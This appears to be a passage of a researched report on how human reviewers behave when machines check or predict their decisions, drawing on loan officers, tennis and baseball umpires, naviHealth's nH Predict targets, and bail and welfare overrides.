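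A change in the cutoff helps show that officers were doing more than correcting typing errors. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 without changing officers' sales targets. Before the change, applications that started just short of the cutoff averaged 3.23 attempts, compared with 2.09 for those that just met it. Afterward, the jump moved to the new cutoff, with an average of 2.76 attempts for applications that started at 12 and 1.93 for those that started at 11.

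The loans that officers pushed through performed worse than others, although they should have performed well if the officers had been acting on good soft information, such as knowing that a rejected customer was reliable. Among loans approved at exactly 11 under the new standard, 10.1% defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.8% of the others. At the old cutoff of 14, the figures were 12.2% and 7.1%. Defaults were also more common when the officer had made the changes quickly, or had reduced the customer's recorded debts and costs, which are easier to leave out than income is to invent. The first rating helped to predict default but the officer's improvement to it did not, so the changes contributed nothing by the standard of the test for added information.

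The loan officers resemble AI overseers more closely than law schools or job applicants do. They were employees handling other people's cases, their pay depended on the outcome, and a model determined the result. But their job was to supply the model with accurate facts, and they had no authority to overrule its decision. Removing the override left them no open way to disagree, but they still used their discretion when entering the inputs. An audit of the final files would have found applicants who met the standard.

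In a later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers who were behind on sales did more of it toward the end of the year.

### What scoring gained

Lenders still had reasons to stop relying on interviews. Software gives an answer quickly and saves an officer's time on easy cases. It also treats applicants with the same figures alike, which leaves less room for an officer to favor friends or act on a prejudice.

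Scores also helped predict defaults. Fannie Mae's research found that the very small share of borrowers with scores of 620 or less accounted for about half of eventual defaults. According to Bubb and Kaufman, after Freddie Mac adopted its cutoffs in 1995, lenders began sending Fannie Mae loans that met Fannie Mae's older rules but that Freddie Mac had often already rejected, and Fannie Mae soon adopted the same cutoffs.

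The losses were concentrated where there was little hard information, so a lender could get much of the benefit by automating well-documented cases and leaving the rest to loan officers. The mortgage software roughly divided the work this way, but it relied heavily on the credit score, which doesn't show how much information is missing from the file. Bubb and Kaufman found that the share of loans with little documentation rose sharply at scores of 620 and 660, which means lenders were asking for less proof from the same borrowers they were examining less closely.

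These lenders used fairly simple formulas on loans made between 1997 and 2010. A current AI model that reads an applicant's bank transactions or letters might capture some of what once counted as soft information. That would reduce what an officer can add, but an officer paid by volume could still choose which documents to submit.

### Lost ability or withdrawn effort?

Most of this evidence suggests that lenders put in less effort rather than lost skill. A lender that carefully examined a borrower with a credit score of 619 but only lightly examined one with 621 still knew how to examine borrowers. Incentives also changed loan officers' work too quickly for a loss of skill to be the main explanation. In an experiment in India, officers rewarded for good loans and penalized for defaults screened applications more carefully than those paid by volume.

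The same experiment offers tentative evidence that pay can affect judgment as well as conduct. Officers with strong incentives to approve loans rated applicants as safer, by as much as 0.3 standard deviations. Ratings still predicted default well under every pay scheme, so officers could tell better applicants from worse ones. Those with strong incentives were more lenient, either because they saw less risk or because they wanted their ratings to justify their approvals.

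Giving loan officers more responsibility seems to improve their judgments. In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers new authority. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that the banks' internal risk ratings then predicted loan outcomes better. The officers may already have had useful knowledge but lacked a reason to gather or report it, though they could also have learned from making the decisions.

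These studies did not test for deskilling, and experienced officers are the least likely to show it. Someone hired after software began handling the easy approvals sees mostly referred cases and may never learn what an ordinary good application looks like. A bank could test this by giving officers old applications with known outcomes and no scores, then comparing those who trained before automation with those who trained after.

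## What do umpires do when a machine checks their calls?

Sports officials are the clearest measured case of human judges whose decisions a machine reviews, because cameras can show within seconds whether a tennis umpire's call was right. A bank, by contrast, may wait a year to learn whether a loan officer judged a borrower well. The roles are the reverse of those in AI oversight, since the machine checks the umpire and is usually more accurate. But umpires are trained people judging other people's cases, and researchers can compare their calls with ground truth before and after the reviews began.

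### Tennis before and after Hawk-Eye

Hawk-Eye tracks a tennis ball with six to ten cameras and calculates where it landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. In 2006, top men's tournaments began letting players challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye settle it. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the umpire had been right. Hawk-Eye had recorded some matches for television before this, so *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) could compare 109 matches without review to 589 with it.

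Umpires rarely make mistakes except when the ball lands close to a line. Before review, they were wrong on 0.6% of all bounces, 14% of those within 100 mm of a line and 33% of those within 20 mm.

After review began, mistakes on balls landing within 100 mm of a line fell by 8%, or 1.1 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.7 points) and the true change could be zero. Umpires made clearly fewer mistakes on balls landing 20 to 100 mm from a line. But on balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, mistakes rose by 34%, or 8.5 points, because umpires had started calling more balls in.

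Almog and colleagues report the first row of this table, and their other figures imply the rest:

| Balls within 20 mm of a line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| All balls that umpires called in | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| Balls just outside, wrongly called in | about 25% | about 33% |
| Balls just inside, wrongly called out | about 40% | about 36% |

Slightly more than half of these balls were in, so umpires had been calling too many of them out. One likely reason is that people tend to see a moving object as farther along its path than it is. With review, the share of balls umpires called in came much closer to the true share, which on its own would look like improvement. But their overall mistake rate on these balls did not fall, and the figures imply that it rose slightly, from 33% to about 35%. On serves it rose by 7.3 percentage points.

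### The cost of stopping a point

The rules for correcting a mistake probably explain the shift. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and a player challenges successfully, the challenger wins the point, which is the correct result. If the umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play has already stopped, so the umpire must either restart the point or give it to the challenger, often with one player furious and the crowd watching the replay on a large screen.

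To estimate how much umpires minded this, Almog and colleagues built a model in which an umpire chooses how much attention to pay and how sure to be before calling a ball out. Paying more attention takes effort but makes the umpire's belief about the ball more accurate. A correct call is worth 1 to the umpire, and a mistake that nobody challenges is worth 0. A mistake that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth

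1 + c

where c is the penalty for being overruled. If c is 0, the umpire cares only that the right result stood in the end. At −1, the embarrassment exactly cancels the relief. Below −1, the umpire would rather the mistake had gone unnoticed.

Calls from before 2006 show how much effort umpires would put in to avoid an ordinary mistake. The model assumes that review didn't change how well umpires could see the ball, so it attributes later changes in their calls to the penalty for being overturned. The estimate of c is −1.37 for balls wrongly called out and −0.90 for balls wrongly called in. The penalty for an overturned "out" call was thus 1.37 times that for an unchallenged mistake, which Almog and colleagues describe as umpires caring 37% more about this error. Players challenged only 45% of wrong "out" calls, so the average penalty for making one rose by only about 17%. The penalty for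 wrongly calling a ball in didn't change detectably.

Umpires seem to have changed their decisions without seeing the ball any better. On the closest balls, they told "in" from "out" about as well as before. Nobody had told them to call more balls in, according to an official who helped introduce Hawk-Eye, and for the first couple of years the tour didn't use Hawk-Eye's data to grade them. Public correction was apparently enough to change their calls, even without a formal score. The shift took more than a year to appear fully and was clearest in early rounds, which use more part-time officials. The study had no later matches without review for comparison, but the pool of umpires stayed much the same.

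Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that final decisions in tennis are still "way better" with Hawk-Eye because it corrects many of the umpires' mistakes (*AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?*, 2024). A similar shift could do more harm where review mainly overturns one kind of decision. Martin's co-author David Almog gives the example of a bail judge who might release fewer people, knowing that an algorithm may overturn a decision to release someone.

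### Baseball umpires under the cameras

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the home-plate umpire decides whether it went through the strike zone, an area above home plate. If it did, it is a strike; if not, it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Since 2008, cameras or radar have tracked pitches in every Major League Baseball stadium, and the league has used such data to grade umpires and give them feedback.

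Umpires have become much more accurate. According to theScore's *Home plate umpires are getting better. Will that hold off the robots?* (2023), they missed 14.3% of ball-strike calls in 2010 and 6.7% in April 2023. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* puts accuracy at a record 92.83% in 2025, and says that every year of pitch tracking except 2024 set a new record.

Mark Williams, the business professor behind theScore's figures, thinks the main reason is that younger umpires have replaced older ones. Ten of the league's 76 full-time umpires retired after the 2022 season. They averaged 58 years old, and all ranked below average in his data. Their replacements were in their thirties and ranked above average. *On the Association of Umpire Performance with Age and Experience in MLB* (Post, Li and Zimmerman, 2026) also found that older and more experienced umpires were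 less accurate, after accounting for the general improvement between 2015 and 2023.

But the age gap is too small to explain most of the improvement. In 2022, umpires in their sixties missed 8% of calls, and those in their twenties and thirties missed 6.6%. At that 1.4-point gap, replacing 10 of the 76 umpires with younger ones would lower the league's error rate by about 0.2 points. The actual drop was 0.5 points between April 2022 and April 2023, and 7.6 points since 2010. Post and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which umpires improved over time, with the younger and less experienced ones improving most. They note that some veterans at first resisted the automated feedback, so the age gap may partly reflect how willing umpires were to learn from it.

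The league attributed the 2023 gain to faster games helping umpires concentrate, but that can't explain the earlier gains. Feedback from the cameras probably explains a good part of them, although there was no major league without cameras for comparison. The umpires' score compared each call with the pitch's measured location, so the surest way to raise it was to call pitches correctly.

### The first season of challenges

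In 2026 Major League Baseball went further and let players challenge calls during the game. The batter, pitcher or catcher taps his cap or helmet, and the Automated Ball-Strike system shows the pitch on the scoreboard and upholds or overturns the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the call is upheld. The Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports 10,557 challenges in the first season, of which 5,686 succeeded.

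Players challenge only calls they think are wrong, so the 54% overturn rate overstates how often umpires are wrong overall. An average game had 4.35 challenges. About 2.3 calls were overturned, which is about 1.6% of the roughly 150 pitches the umpire had to judge. The actual error rate is higher, because the 1.6% leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged. Williams counted about 11 missed calls per game in 2023, using an earlier definition of the strike zone.

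The overturn rate also depends on who challenges the call. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%, though they were all challenging the same umpires. An umpire who stopped making obvious mistakes would leave players with only close calls to contest, so his overturn rate might not fall.

Being corrected in public bothered some umpires. Two weeks into the season, the journalist Ken Rosenthal reported that some of them resented a "near-impossible standard", according to Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026). At a game in Cincinnati described by Front Office Sports (2026), the crowd roared when the system overturned two straight third-strike calls by the umpire C.B. Bucknor. Players challenged six more of his calls in that game and won four.

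### Did the strike zone move?

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, examined 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026 to find out where umpires actually drew the edges of the zone. For each edge, they modeled the chance that an umpire would call a strike as

1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is how far inside the edge the pitch was, in inches, with negative values for pitches outside. The umpire's own line lies α inches outside the official one, and σ measures how gradually calls change from ball to strike. If α and σ are both 1, a pitch one inch outside the edge has a 50% chance of being called a strike, and a pitch exactly on the edge has a 73% chance. A change in α means umpires have moved their line, while a smaller σ means they apply it more consistently.

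In 2026 the edge of the strike zone umpires called moved toward the machine's zone by more than the trend of the previous 11 seasons predicted. Their consistency mostly followed its existing trend. As in tennis, umpires seem to have changed where they set the boundary more than how well they saw the ball.

The move had at least one other possible cause. In the same year, the league redefined the strike zone as a rectangle 17 inches wide that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. This is slightly smaller than the zone umpires had been using, so they may have been following the new rule. The challenge system also applied to every umpire at once, so there was no comparison group. FanSided reports that umpires had already begun to call fewer borderline strikes in 2025, before any regular-season challenges. They may have been preparing for the new system, or something else may have changed.

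After an overturned call, umpires adjusted their calls near that edge of the strike zone, but the adjustment didn't consistently last into their next game. Their calls also still depended on the count (the number of balls and strikes so far in the at-bat), although only the pitch's location should matter. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (Cho and Lee, 2026) found that this bias disappeared from the calls in South Korea's top league, which replaced umpires' ball-strike calls entirely in 2024. Reviewing only some calls left more of the human judgment in place, including its biases.

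### Calling pitches as the machine would

Before the 2026 season, some writers expected umpires to imitate the machine. AARP's *Are You Ready for Robots to Call Balls and Strikes?* quotes the baseball journalist Jayson Stark, who thought umpires would soon tire of having their calls overturned and would avoid it "by calling balls and strikes the way they think the robots would call them." He based this on experience in Triple-A, the highest minor league, which had tested the system.

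Bryan Walsh took up the idea in Vox's *What baseball's "robot umpires" tell us about the future of work* (2026) and wrote that Triple-A umpires had already begun trying to guess the machine's answer. He concluded that the umpire becomes a rough draft for the machine and that human expertise declines. But the passage AARP quotes is a prediction, and neither writer offers measurements of Triple-A umpires' calls. The best evidence is the study by Lee and colleagues, which fits the prediction but can't show that umpires were trying to guess the machine's answer.

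In baseball, it is also hard to see what is wrong with umpires guessing the machine's call. The league now defines a strike by the same zone the machine uses, so an umpire who imitates the machine and one who applies the rule will make the same calls unless the machine measures a pitch wrongly. Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires independently, adopted the machine's zone for this reason, according to its *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026). Using the machine as the standard is reasonable for a rule about where a ball went, and it gives umpires something accurate to learn from. Reviewers who must match a machine where no ground truth exists cannot be sure that they are learning from something accurate.

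### When the machine's help ends

In two minor leagues, the Florida State League from 2021 and the Pacific Coast League in 2022, the automated system made the ball-strike calls instead of just reviewing them. Umpires who later moved to a league without the system had to judge pitches for themselves again. *Essays on Human Capital* (Cho, 2024; not the Cho who studied the Korean league) uses these moves to measure how the umpires' skill changed. It covers more than 62,000 games and compares these umpires with others who never had the system's help.

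Umpires were 6.4 percentage points more accurate with the machine. Without it, they were 2.0 points less accurate than before they first used it, a drop about as large as the gap between a median umpire and one in the bottom 5%. On harder pitches, the drop was 3.7 points. The best umpires' accuracy fell the most, by 4.7 points, while the decline among weaker umpires was too small to distinguish from zero.

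After a full season with the machine, umpires recovered slowly:

| Time since returning to unaided calls | Accuracy compared with before the machine |
|---|---|
| First game | −3.6 points |
| Middle of the season | −1.7 points |
| End of the season | −1.0 point |

Lack of practice doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The minor leagues canceled their 2020 season because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The umpires who missed it lost only about 0.8 points in their first month back, relative to major-league umpires, who worked a shortened season. A year of relaying the machine's calls may have done more harm than a year without games.

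Umpires might also have returned still using the machine's strike zone, which in early versions differed from the one that umpires and players were used to. That would be a change in standards rather than a loss of skill. But it can't easily explain their calls at first base, where umpires judge whether a runner is safe. When umpires who had worked with the machine were at first base, teams asked for 44% more video reviews, and the whole increase came from calls that the reviews overturned.

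Umpires under a challenge system still judge every pitch themselves before any machine review. This keeps them in practice, so Cho's result may not apply to them.

### Three points at Wimbledon

An umpire who copies an accurate evaluator makes better calls but no longer provides a separate check when the evaluator fails. Removing the human judges has the same drawback. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system, also called Hawk-Eye, that called every ball. During a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal that year, someone switched the system off by mistake.

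The electronic system stayed off for three points before anyone noticed, according to *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025). During one of those points, Pavlyuchenkova was a point from winning the game when Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed out, but no call came. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, could have ruled on it himself but ordered the players to replay the point, and Kartal won the game. Pavlyuchenkova, who won the match, said Helwerth told her afterward that he had thought the ball was out.

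If so, Helwerth had an independent judgment and didn't use it. The tournament's chief executive assumed he hadn't seen the ball well enough, which is plausible, since watching that line had always been a line judge's job. Two officials should have told him the system was off, but neither did. Wimbledon has since made it impossible for operators to switch off the tracking manually. This prevents the same mistake, but there are still no line judges to make the calls if the system fails in some other way.

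Baseball's challenge system handles an outage better because the umpire has already called the pitch, and his call stands if the machine fails. He can call pitches without the machine even if he learned the zone entirely from it, because he still watches each pitch himself.

An umpire is less useful if the machine keeps running but gives wrong answers. The San Mateo Daily Journal describes an Athletics batter who challenged a called strike. The system confirmed the call, although a replay showed the ball 0.8 inches too low. The umpire and the machine had apparently made the same mistake, and the batter's team lost a challenge even though he was right.

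One such error matters little, but a lasting fault would be harder to catch if umpires learned from it. Suppose the cameras slipped so that every pitch appeared an inch higher than it was. At first, the machine would overturn an unusual number of calls on low pitches, and the league might investigate. If umpires responded by lowering their strike zone an inch, the overturn rate would return to normal while the fault remained. To find it, the league would need to have the pitches measured again without those cameras, by someone whose calls the system had never corrected.

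## What happens when reviewers are rewarded for agreeing with the system they review?

An umpire who copies the machine is copying accurate calls, but a nurse who uses a computer's prediction to review how long a patient should stay in a nursing home can't be sure the prediction is accurate. Her employer can't easily find out whether she was right, but it can count how often she agrees with the computer. Economists studied a similar problem long before reviewers worked with AI, with a boss's opinion in place of the computer's prediction.

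### The worker who guesses what the boss thinks

Employees may tell a boss what she wants to hear even if she doesn't enjoy flattery. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traces this to the firm's need to make people work hard. The firm can't observe effort directly, and often can't check a worker's conclusions against the truth, so it compares them with a superior's opinion. A simplified version of the model goes like this:

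1. A worker investigates what a project will cost and arrives at an estimate, w. The harder he works, the more accurate w is.
2. His superior has a rough opinion of her own, m.
3. The firm pays him more the closer his report is to m. This rewards effort, because a careful estimate and the superior's opinion both tend to lie near the truth.
4. The worker also has a hunch, h, about what his superior thinks. To get as close as possible to m, he reports a weighted average of w and h.

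If the errors are independent and nobody knew anything about the cost beforehand, the best weight on the hunch is

k = (σ_w² + σ_m²) / (σ_w² + σ_m² + σ_h²)

Here σ_w², σ_m² and σ_h² are the variances of the errors in the worker's estimate, the superior's opinion and the hunch. If all three are equal, k is 2/3, and a worker who finds that the project will cost $100,000 but thinks his superior expects $70,000 will report $80,000.

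The worker may have recorded every invoice accurately and adjusted only his conclusion. His superior still loses information, because she doesn't know what he thought her opinion was. Another worker who found a cost of $80,000 and believed she agreed would have sent the same report. She can correct for her own opinion but not for his errors in guessing it. In this example, the best estimate she can recover from his report has five times the error variance of his original one.

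Stronger incentives therefore make workers try harder but report less honestly. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest, and that pressure to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized.

### When the superior is an algorithm

Much of this also applies if the firm compares reports with an algorithm's output. The firm still can't see how carefully a reviewer read the case and may not learn the right answer for months, but agreement is still easy to count.

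But the worker in the model has only a hunch about his superior's opinion, while a reviewer can usually see the algorithm's output on her screen. That makes σ_h² zero and k equal to 1, so a reviewer who cares only about her score copies the output exactly. She also has no reason to read the case, whereas the reward gave the worker some reason to investigate, because doing so helped him guess what his superior thought.

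Hiding the system's output until reviewers have answered would restore some of their incentive to investigate. However, they could still learn to predict its usual answers, much as raters of AI output can learn to guess the consensus that an employer scores them against.

A superior can also ask about a surprising report and change her mind, whereas an algorithm's prediction stays the same unless someone enters new facts or retrains the algorithm. The formula leaves out the reviewer's conscience. A nurse who thinks a patient will be harmed may disagree with the algorithm even if that lowers her score, so real reviewers will probably conform less than the formula predicts.

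### A hundred cases

Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 60 right. A reviewer is right 80% of the time, whether or not the machine is. If she reports honestly, she catches 32 of the machine's 40 errors and wrongly flags 12 of its 60 correct outputs. She agrees with it in 56 of the 100 cases, made up of the other 48 correct outputs and the 8 errors she misses.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the machine | Machine errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly flagged | Final decisions right |
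|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 56% | 32 | 12 | 80 |
| Meets a 90% target | 90% | about 7 | about 3 | about 65 |
| Copies the machine | 100% | 0 | 0 | 60 |

In the middle row, she gives up overrides at random until only 10 of the 44 are left. She would do better by keeping the ones she was surest of, but even if all 10 were correct, only 70 decisions would be right. An employer who ranked these reviewers by how often they agreed with the system would put the most useful one last.

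### naviHealth's length-of-stay targets

The best-documented dispute over such a target concerns naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group that manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth for the health news site STAT in 2023, in a series available on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

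naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of 6 million earlier patients. It estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing home and what therapy and help they will need. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it predicted 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when her medical notes showed she couldn't dress or use the bathroom without help. A federal judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

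The overseers in this case are naviHealth's care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists. They follow patients' progress and can approve a longer stay. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), there are about 2,000 of them, and they can't deny care. If a coordinator can't determine that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians decides.

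According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, coordinators had a target in 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. In 2023 the target was less than 1%. It applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so if the software projected a total of 100 days for 10 patients, they could stay 101. One document listed the target among a coordinator's performance goals, and a presentation showed how a group of employees performed against it each month.

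A training document also told coordinators how to respond when a nursing home thought a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to point out that the projection was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

A 1% limit is very tight when applied to one coordinator's patients. Suppose a coordinator handles 580 patients a year, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, and that the predictions are right on average but individual stays typically differ from them by 10 days. By chance alone, the coordinator's yearly total would typically be off by about 2.4%, and about a third of coordinators would miss the target even if they had judged every case correctly. Chance would hardly matter across a whole company's patients, so it makes a great difference whether naviHealth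 applied the target to individual coordinators.

Former coordinators told Ross and Herman that supervisors held them personally to the target, and that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing it. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload. Her account doesn't show that the company would have fired her for missing the target alone.

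In 2021, before the documented targets, some staff complained that physicians were overruling their requests to extend care for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A former medical reviewer said the job had become following the algorithm and "basically not using your clinical judgment." Others thought the software was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

The company's spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. Supervisors would look into the reasons if someone missed it, but wouldn't apply it to an individual patient or judge an employee by it alone. In its 2026 memorandum, UnitedHealth Group states that only physicians deny coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they don't rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan for discharge and to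 help decide when to review a patient's progress.

Even if physicians make every denial, as the company says, the target could still affect the result. A coordinator who would have approved another week may refer the case to a physician instead, because every extra day counts against her. Ross and Herman report that coordinators also assembled the medical records and decided whether to press for more care or recommend a denial. A physician who never looked at the prediction could therefore be working from a recommendation that the target had influenced.

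The former coordinators described changes in their conduct more than in their judgment. They still thought their patients needed more care, and said the target made them choose between their job performance and their conscience. But these few people objected strongly enough to talk to reporters, and colleagues who had come to believe the predicted dates were right would have had no reason to complain.

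### The lawsuit

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, paid for nearly a year of his care after UnitedHealth stopped covering it. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors, set the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and disciplined and dismissed those who departed from the predictions. The complaint relies on STAT's reporting for the target and the discipline, so it doesn't independently confirm either.

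UnitedHealth Group denies all of this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Because it denies the paragraph about the target as a whole, it is unclear whether the company disputes that the target existed or only the plaintiffs' account of its purpose and effects.

The complaint is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base it on their belief that patients win over 90% of appeals against denials. But people probably appeal the denials that look weakest, and winning an appeal doesn't show what the software predicted. The plaintiffs' figure for how few patients appeal, 0.2%, comes from a different kind of insurance. Across Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole, patients appealed about 12% of refusals to approve care in advance in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Potter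 (2026), *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be from about 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the denials nobody appealed were wrong.

In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its coverage decisions.

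The most important ruling for oversight so far concerns the coordinators' performance measures, which UnitedHealth argued were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. In its March *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument and told the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators. Those documents could settle whether managers applied the target to individuals. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

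The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is weak evidence of the target's effect, because naviHealth brought other changes too and the documented targets date from 2022 and 2023.

As of September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) had given the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to request certification and required the case to be ready for trial by December 6, 2027. Those dates may change, because on September 1 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and told both sides to propose new deadlines. The amendment adds a defense based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits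 over prices filed with regulators. It responds to the plaintiffs' argument, restated in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that they overpaid for their insurance.

### Overrides in courts and welfare offices

From 2014, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category. Niklas (2019), in *Poland: Government to Scrap Controversial Unemployment Scoring System*, reports that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, partly because they lacked time and feared repercussions from supervisors. That figure alone doesn't show that clerks deferred too much.

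Judges in Kentucky were much freer to disagree. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for people at low or moderate risk. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) analyzed more than a million criminal cases and found only a small increase in releases before trial. Judges did change how they set bail, but they gradually returned to their old habits. Judges have far more job security than clerks, which may explain part of the contrast, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

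Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence on whether people can recognize a wrong score. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and a technical fault made the county's software show some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores the software should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call and from other records, so they could form their own view.

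But needing approval is a milder pressure than having a target. In interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), workers in the county said that organizational pressures and incentives also affected how much they relied on the software.

### Unequal blame

Reviewers may conform without any target if they expect more blame for a wrong override than for following a wrong output. Suppose a reviewer thinks the machine is wrong with probability p. If she wants to minimize the blame she expects, she should override when

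p > B_o / (B_o + B_f)

where B_o is the blame for a wrong override and B_f is the blame for letting a machine error stand. If they are equal, she overrides whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings three times the blame, she has to be more than 75% sure.

That would stop the honest reviewer in the hundred cases from ever overriding the machine, unless she can tell her stronger objections from her weaker ones. When she disagrees with the machine, she is right 32 times out of 44 (73%). If she never overrides it, her record will look exactly like that of someone who copies it.

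Bernstein and colleagues (2025) measured one form of this difference in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI system had missed it too, 50.0% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. At that ratio of blame, a reviewer would need to be about 59% sure the AI was wrong before overriding it, so this difference alone would not stop the reviewer in the example from speaking up. Real jurors hear far more evidence, and the study didn't test how much people would blame a radiologist who overrode the AI by reporting a bleed that wasn't there.

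Fear of blame can also make people follow advice they would otherwise find too risky. A bail judge who releases someone may face public anger if that person commits a violent crime, while a judge who detains someone unnecessarily rarely hears about it. Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 40%. Albright suggests that following the recommendation partly protects judges from blame if the release goes badly. The data fit this explanation but can't show what judges were thinking. If the explanation is right, the algorithm offset an existing bias in how people blame judges, and some of the extra agreement may have been an improvement.

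### The case for limiting discretion

An employer might reasonably want fewer overrides if most of them are mistakes. If the machine were right in 95 of the hundred cases instead of 60, the same reviewer would override it 23 times, and only four of those overrides would be correct.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, where many new employees soon leave. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Some managers often made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available, and their hires left sooner than other managers' hires from similar applicants. If these managers had noticed something that the test missed, their hires should have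 stayed at least as long, so the result suggests that many exceptions came from bias or error.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared bail judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An agreement target for every judge would prevent many bad overrides, but it would also suppress the useful overrides made by this 10%.

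Firms also have reasons to limit discretion with a rule instead of a score. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) argues that firms will typically respond to supervisors who favor some employees over others with bureaucratic procedures, even though these sometimes give a worse result in a particular case. Monitoring supervisors' decisions directly could create yes men. A firm that requires managers to hire green applicants first has openly taken the decision away from them. With an agreement target, managers still appear to be deciding, so the firm may count their approval as a second opinion when it only repeats the system's recommendation.

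None of these studies treats agreement as proof that a decision was right. Hoffman and colleagues could judge the exceptions because managers had been free to make them and the researchers knew how long people stayed in their jobs. If the firms had required complete agreement from the start, they would have had no exceptions to study and no way to notice if the test later became less accurate. An employer that wants fewer bad overrides could instead track how each reviewer's overrides turn out and restrict only the reviewers who are repeatedly wrong. Where it can't observe the result, as with a patient sent home who might have recovered faster in the nursing home, it could ask a second clinician to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the prediction.

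## Does working with AI weaken people's ability to judge without it?

A reviewer who copies a machine's answers to protect her score also gets less practice at judging cases. If her employer later drops the agreement target, she will be free to disagree with the machine but may no longer recognize when it is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem among operators of automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

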